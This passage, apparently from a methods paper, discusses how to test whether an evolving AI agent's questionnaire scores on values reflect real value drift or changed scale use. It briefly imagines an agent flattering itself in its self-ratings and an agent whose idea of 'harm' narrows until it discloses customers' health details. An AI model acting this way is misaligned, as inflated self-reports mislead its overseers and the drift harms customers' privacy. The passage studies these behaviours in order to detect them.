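The simplest test is to delete the memory store from a fork of the agent and repeat the questionnaire. Suppose the average answer on the caring items was 4.0 at release and 4.6 in month six, and falls to 4.1 without the memory. Most of the rise then depends on the stored notes, so changed weights or a changed model service are unlikely to be the main explanation. Replacing the notes with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from having a long context. But deleting all the notes can't show whether they changed the agent's priorities, its reading of the items or its use of the scale, because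 it reverses all three. Deleting only the advice to stop hedging is more informative. If that alone lowers the average to 4.2, a change in how the agent uses the scale becomes the leading explanation. The effects of deleting notes separately may not sum to the effect of deleting them all, since one note can change how the agent applies another.

Fixed vignettes test the agent's use of the scale more directly. The researcher writes short descriptions of invented people, such as Ana, who stays late twice a month to help a colleague. At each checkpoint, forks of the agent read the same description and rate how similar Ana is to the person in the caring item, on the usual six-point scale. If her rating rises from 4 ("moderately like") to 5 ("like") along with the agent's rating of itself, recalibration can explain both changes. If her rating stays at 4 while the agent's self-rating rises from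 4 to 5, a general change in how it uses the labels is unlikely, though it may have begun to flatter itself. Ana's rating may also change because the agent's idea of caring has changed, even if its use of the labels has not.

In a third check, the agent restates the item in its own words and says who belongs to "the people dear to him". Coders who don't know when each answer was given can then compare the answers from release and month six. This catches obvious misreadings, but the agent's explanation may not match what determined its rating. It is safer to replace the phrase with more specific ones and compare the scores, as in this invented example.

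| Wording of the item | At release | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| "the people dear to him" | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| "his family" | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| "the people he works with every day" | 3.2 | 4.9 |

At release, the agent responded to the original item as it did to the family version. In month six, it responds to the item as it does to the colleagues version, so it now seems to read the phrase differently. But its rating for colleagues has also risen by 1.7 points under a wording that leaves little room for reinterpretation. A change in attachment may have caused the change in reading, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result as a misunderstanding.

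The most demanding check is to plant a change and see whether the instrument recovers it. The researcher trains some copies on examples of putting colleagues first, in several doses, and trains others only to write more decisively. Suppose one unit of the caring treatment raises the caring score by 0.8 and an index of extreme answers by 0.1, while one unit of the style treatment raises them by 0.3 and 0.9. If the agent's caring score has risen by 0.4 and its index by 0.6, then

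$$0.8c + 0.3s = 0.4, \qquad 0.1c + 0.9s = 0.6,$$

where c and s are the amounts of each treatment that would produce the observed changes. The solution is c = 0.26 and s = 0.64. About 0.21 of the 0.4-point rise would come from caring and 0.19 from style.

This would show that the instrument responds to caring, and how strongly it also responds to style. The test assumes that the effects are additive and that months of ordinary work change an agent in the same way as the planted treatments, which is far from certain. The phrase "a change of known size" is also problematic, because the researcher knows how many training examples a copy received but not how much more it now cares. Estimating that requires a measure independent of the instrument, such as how much of its own working time a copy gives up to help a colleague, and the copy's ability must stay constant for that measure to be fair.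 Training might also teach a copy to describe itself as caring without changing how it behaves otherwise, so the instrument fails the check if the score rises but the copy helps no more than before.

### What to report when invariance fails

If at least two of the three items are stable, the researcher can report a partially invariant comparison, ideally next to the estimate from the full scalar model. In the illustration, the researcher would report both 0.30 and 0.40 and name the item responsible for the difference. Evidence from the vignettes or the reworded items should support the choice of stable items.

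How many parameters to free is a matter of judgement. *The validity of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* tested a questionnaire about children's behaviour at the start of a study and at follow-up, with answers from 216 parents. Requiring equal thresholds lowered the CFI by 0.020. Dropping seven of the 50 equalities reduced the fall to 0.008, within the usual limit of 0.01, but the chi-square difference was still highly significant, at 111.6 for 43 degrees of freedom. Because the seven were chosen from the data, another sample might well have led to a different set.

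When no two items are clearly stable, reporting each item separately is less misleading than reporting a single score. For example, a report could say that the agent rates itself 0.8 points higher on helping the people dear to it and no differently on the other two items. That would describe the agent's answers correctly whatever the items measure, and readers could judge from the wording what the change means.

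If even the configural model fails, so that the items no longer group together as they did, the researcher should not compare caring scores. The answers and their changed correlations are still worth publishing. Reporting only the average would hide the failure, and leaving out caring altogether may hide the most interesting change in the study. Before the first measurement, the researcher should write down how each possible result will be reported.

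### When "harm" comes to mean something else

Another invented item is "It is important to him never to harm anyone." The agent answers 6 both at release and in month six. At release it counts passing on a customer's health details as harm, but after six months with a sales team it counts only injuries and financial losses.

This is arguably measurement error, because the questionnaire is supposed to compare the same attribute on two dates, and the two answers refer to different sets of acts. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) states that if a test doesn't work equally well for two groups, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between them. If the comparison is between two dates instead, the researcher can't subtract one score from the other in either case. On this view, the remedy is an item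 that names the acts, so that the agent can't decide for itself what the word covers.

However, the changed understanding may be what the researcher was looking for. *Embracing Measurement Model Dynamics with Latent Markov Factor Analysis* (2026) criticises treating changes in a measurement model as a nuisance, because they can reveal how people's experience depends on their circumstances. The argument concerns constructs such as emotions and well-being, but it is at least as persuasive for values. An agent could keep every priority it states and still behave quite differently, because the words now cover different cases. For example, it could remain just as committed to avoiding harm but pass on a customer's health details because it no longer counts that as harm.

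Much of the disagreement disappears if the researcher separately measures how much weight the agent gives to avoiding whatever it considers harmful and which acts it considers harmful. Suppose that, both at release and in month six, the agent refuses 90 per cent of the requests it recognises as harmful and never refuses others. If it recognises disclosing health details as harmful 95 per cent of the time at release but only 30 per cent in month six, its refusal rate for such requests falls from about 86 to 27 per cent, even though the weight hasn't changed. It would be wrong to report either that the agent cares less about avoiding what it considers harmful or that its values are stable.

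For safety purposes, such a narrowing should count as value drift, because customers' privacy now matters less in the agent's decisions. But it isn't a change along the scale the questionnaire was meant to measure. Measuring the narrowing requires a fixed list of cases that the agent classifies at every checkpoint, and a record of what it does when it encounters them.

A changed classification may reflect new knowledge rather than drift. For example, the agent may have learned that a purchase history can reveal an illness, and so count more disclosures as harmful than before, even though its concern for customers is the same. To test this, the researcher can give the new facts to a fork of the release checkpoint and ask it to classify the same cases. If the fork's answers match the agent's from month six, the new knowledge is enough to explain the difference. If they don't, something else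 in the agent has probably changed.

A change in a loading also does not establish that the factor's meaning has changed. In Molenaar's example, several radar stations track aeroplanes. Each aeroplane is a factor in the model, and its loadings depend on its angle to each station. The loadings change continuously as the aeroplanes move, but the aeroplanes stay the same. Molenaar has proposed a broader mathematical definition of invariance that would allow for such cases, but presented it in 2015 as a conjecture that still needed work. In an agent, a new skill could change how strongly its concern for customers shows in its behaviour without changing the concern itself. However, researchers cannot assume that an agent's idea of harm stays the same, as radar operators can with an aeroplane.

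### Existing proposals and how far they have been tested

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for reporting. It proposes a "Machine Mindprint", a profile of an AI agent on eight dimensions, including calibration, resistance to suggestion and correct tool use. A "Validity Passport" accompanies the profile and records the conditions under which it holds, including the model version, tools, memory policy, sampling settings and test version. The passport also lists confidence intervals, a time window, the drift status and an expiry date.

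The passport addresses a real problem, since value scores from the day of release are often quoted without any indication of how long to trust them. Readers would also need details such as "memory policy". But a calendar date is a poor basis for expiry for an evolving agent, which may be unchanged after six idle months yet need a new test after a week in which it acquired twenty skills. It would make more sense for a profile to expire after a set number of sessions, or as soon as the agent gains a skill, a tool or a new kind of user.

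Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also call for tests of measurement invariance, which they define as a test's consistency across models, languages, domains and deployment settings. They treat stability over time mainly as a matter of reliability and drift monitoring, to be checked by repeating the same tests and comparing the profiles. For an agent that learns, this comparison isn't enough unless the researcher also tests invariance between the test dates.

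The Mindprint is so far a framework, with example uses in fields such as medicine and law. Its immediate task, according to the paper, is to develop first protocols robust enough to be tested and criticised. The sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe is also a proposal, and they recommend building early versions for today's agents to find out how serious the problems of sensitivity and multiple attractors are. Latent Markov factor analysis has been tested in extensive simulations, and *How to explore within-person and between-person measurement model differences* (Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and De Roover, 2022) presents software for it that anyone can use. However, the method was developed for people who answer short questionnaires on their phones. Applying it to the copies of an agent would first require a study that records their answers item by item at many checkpoints.
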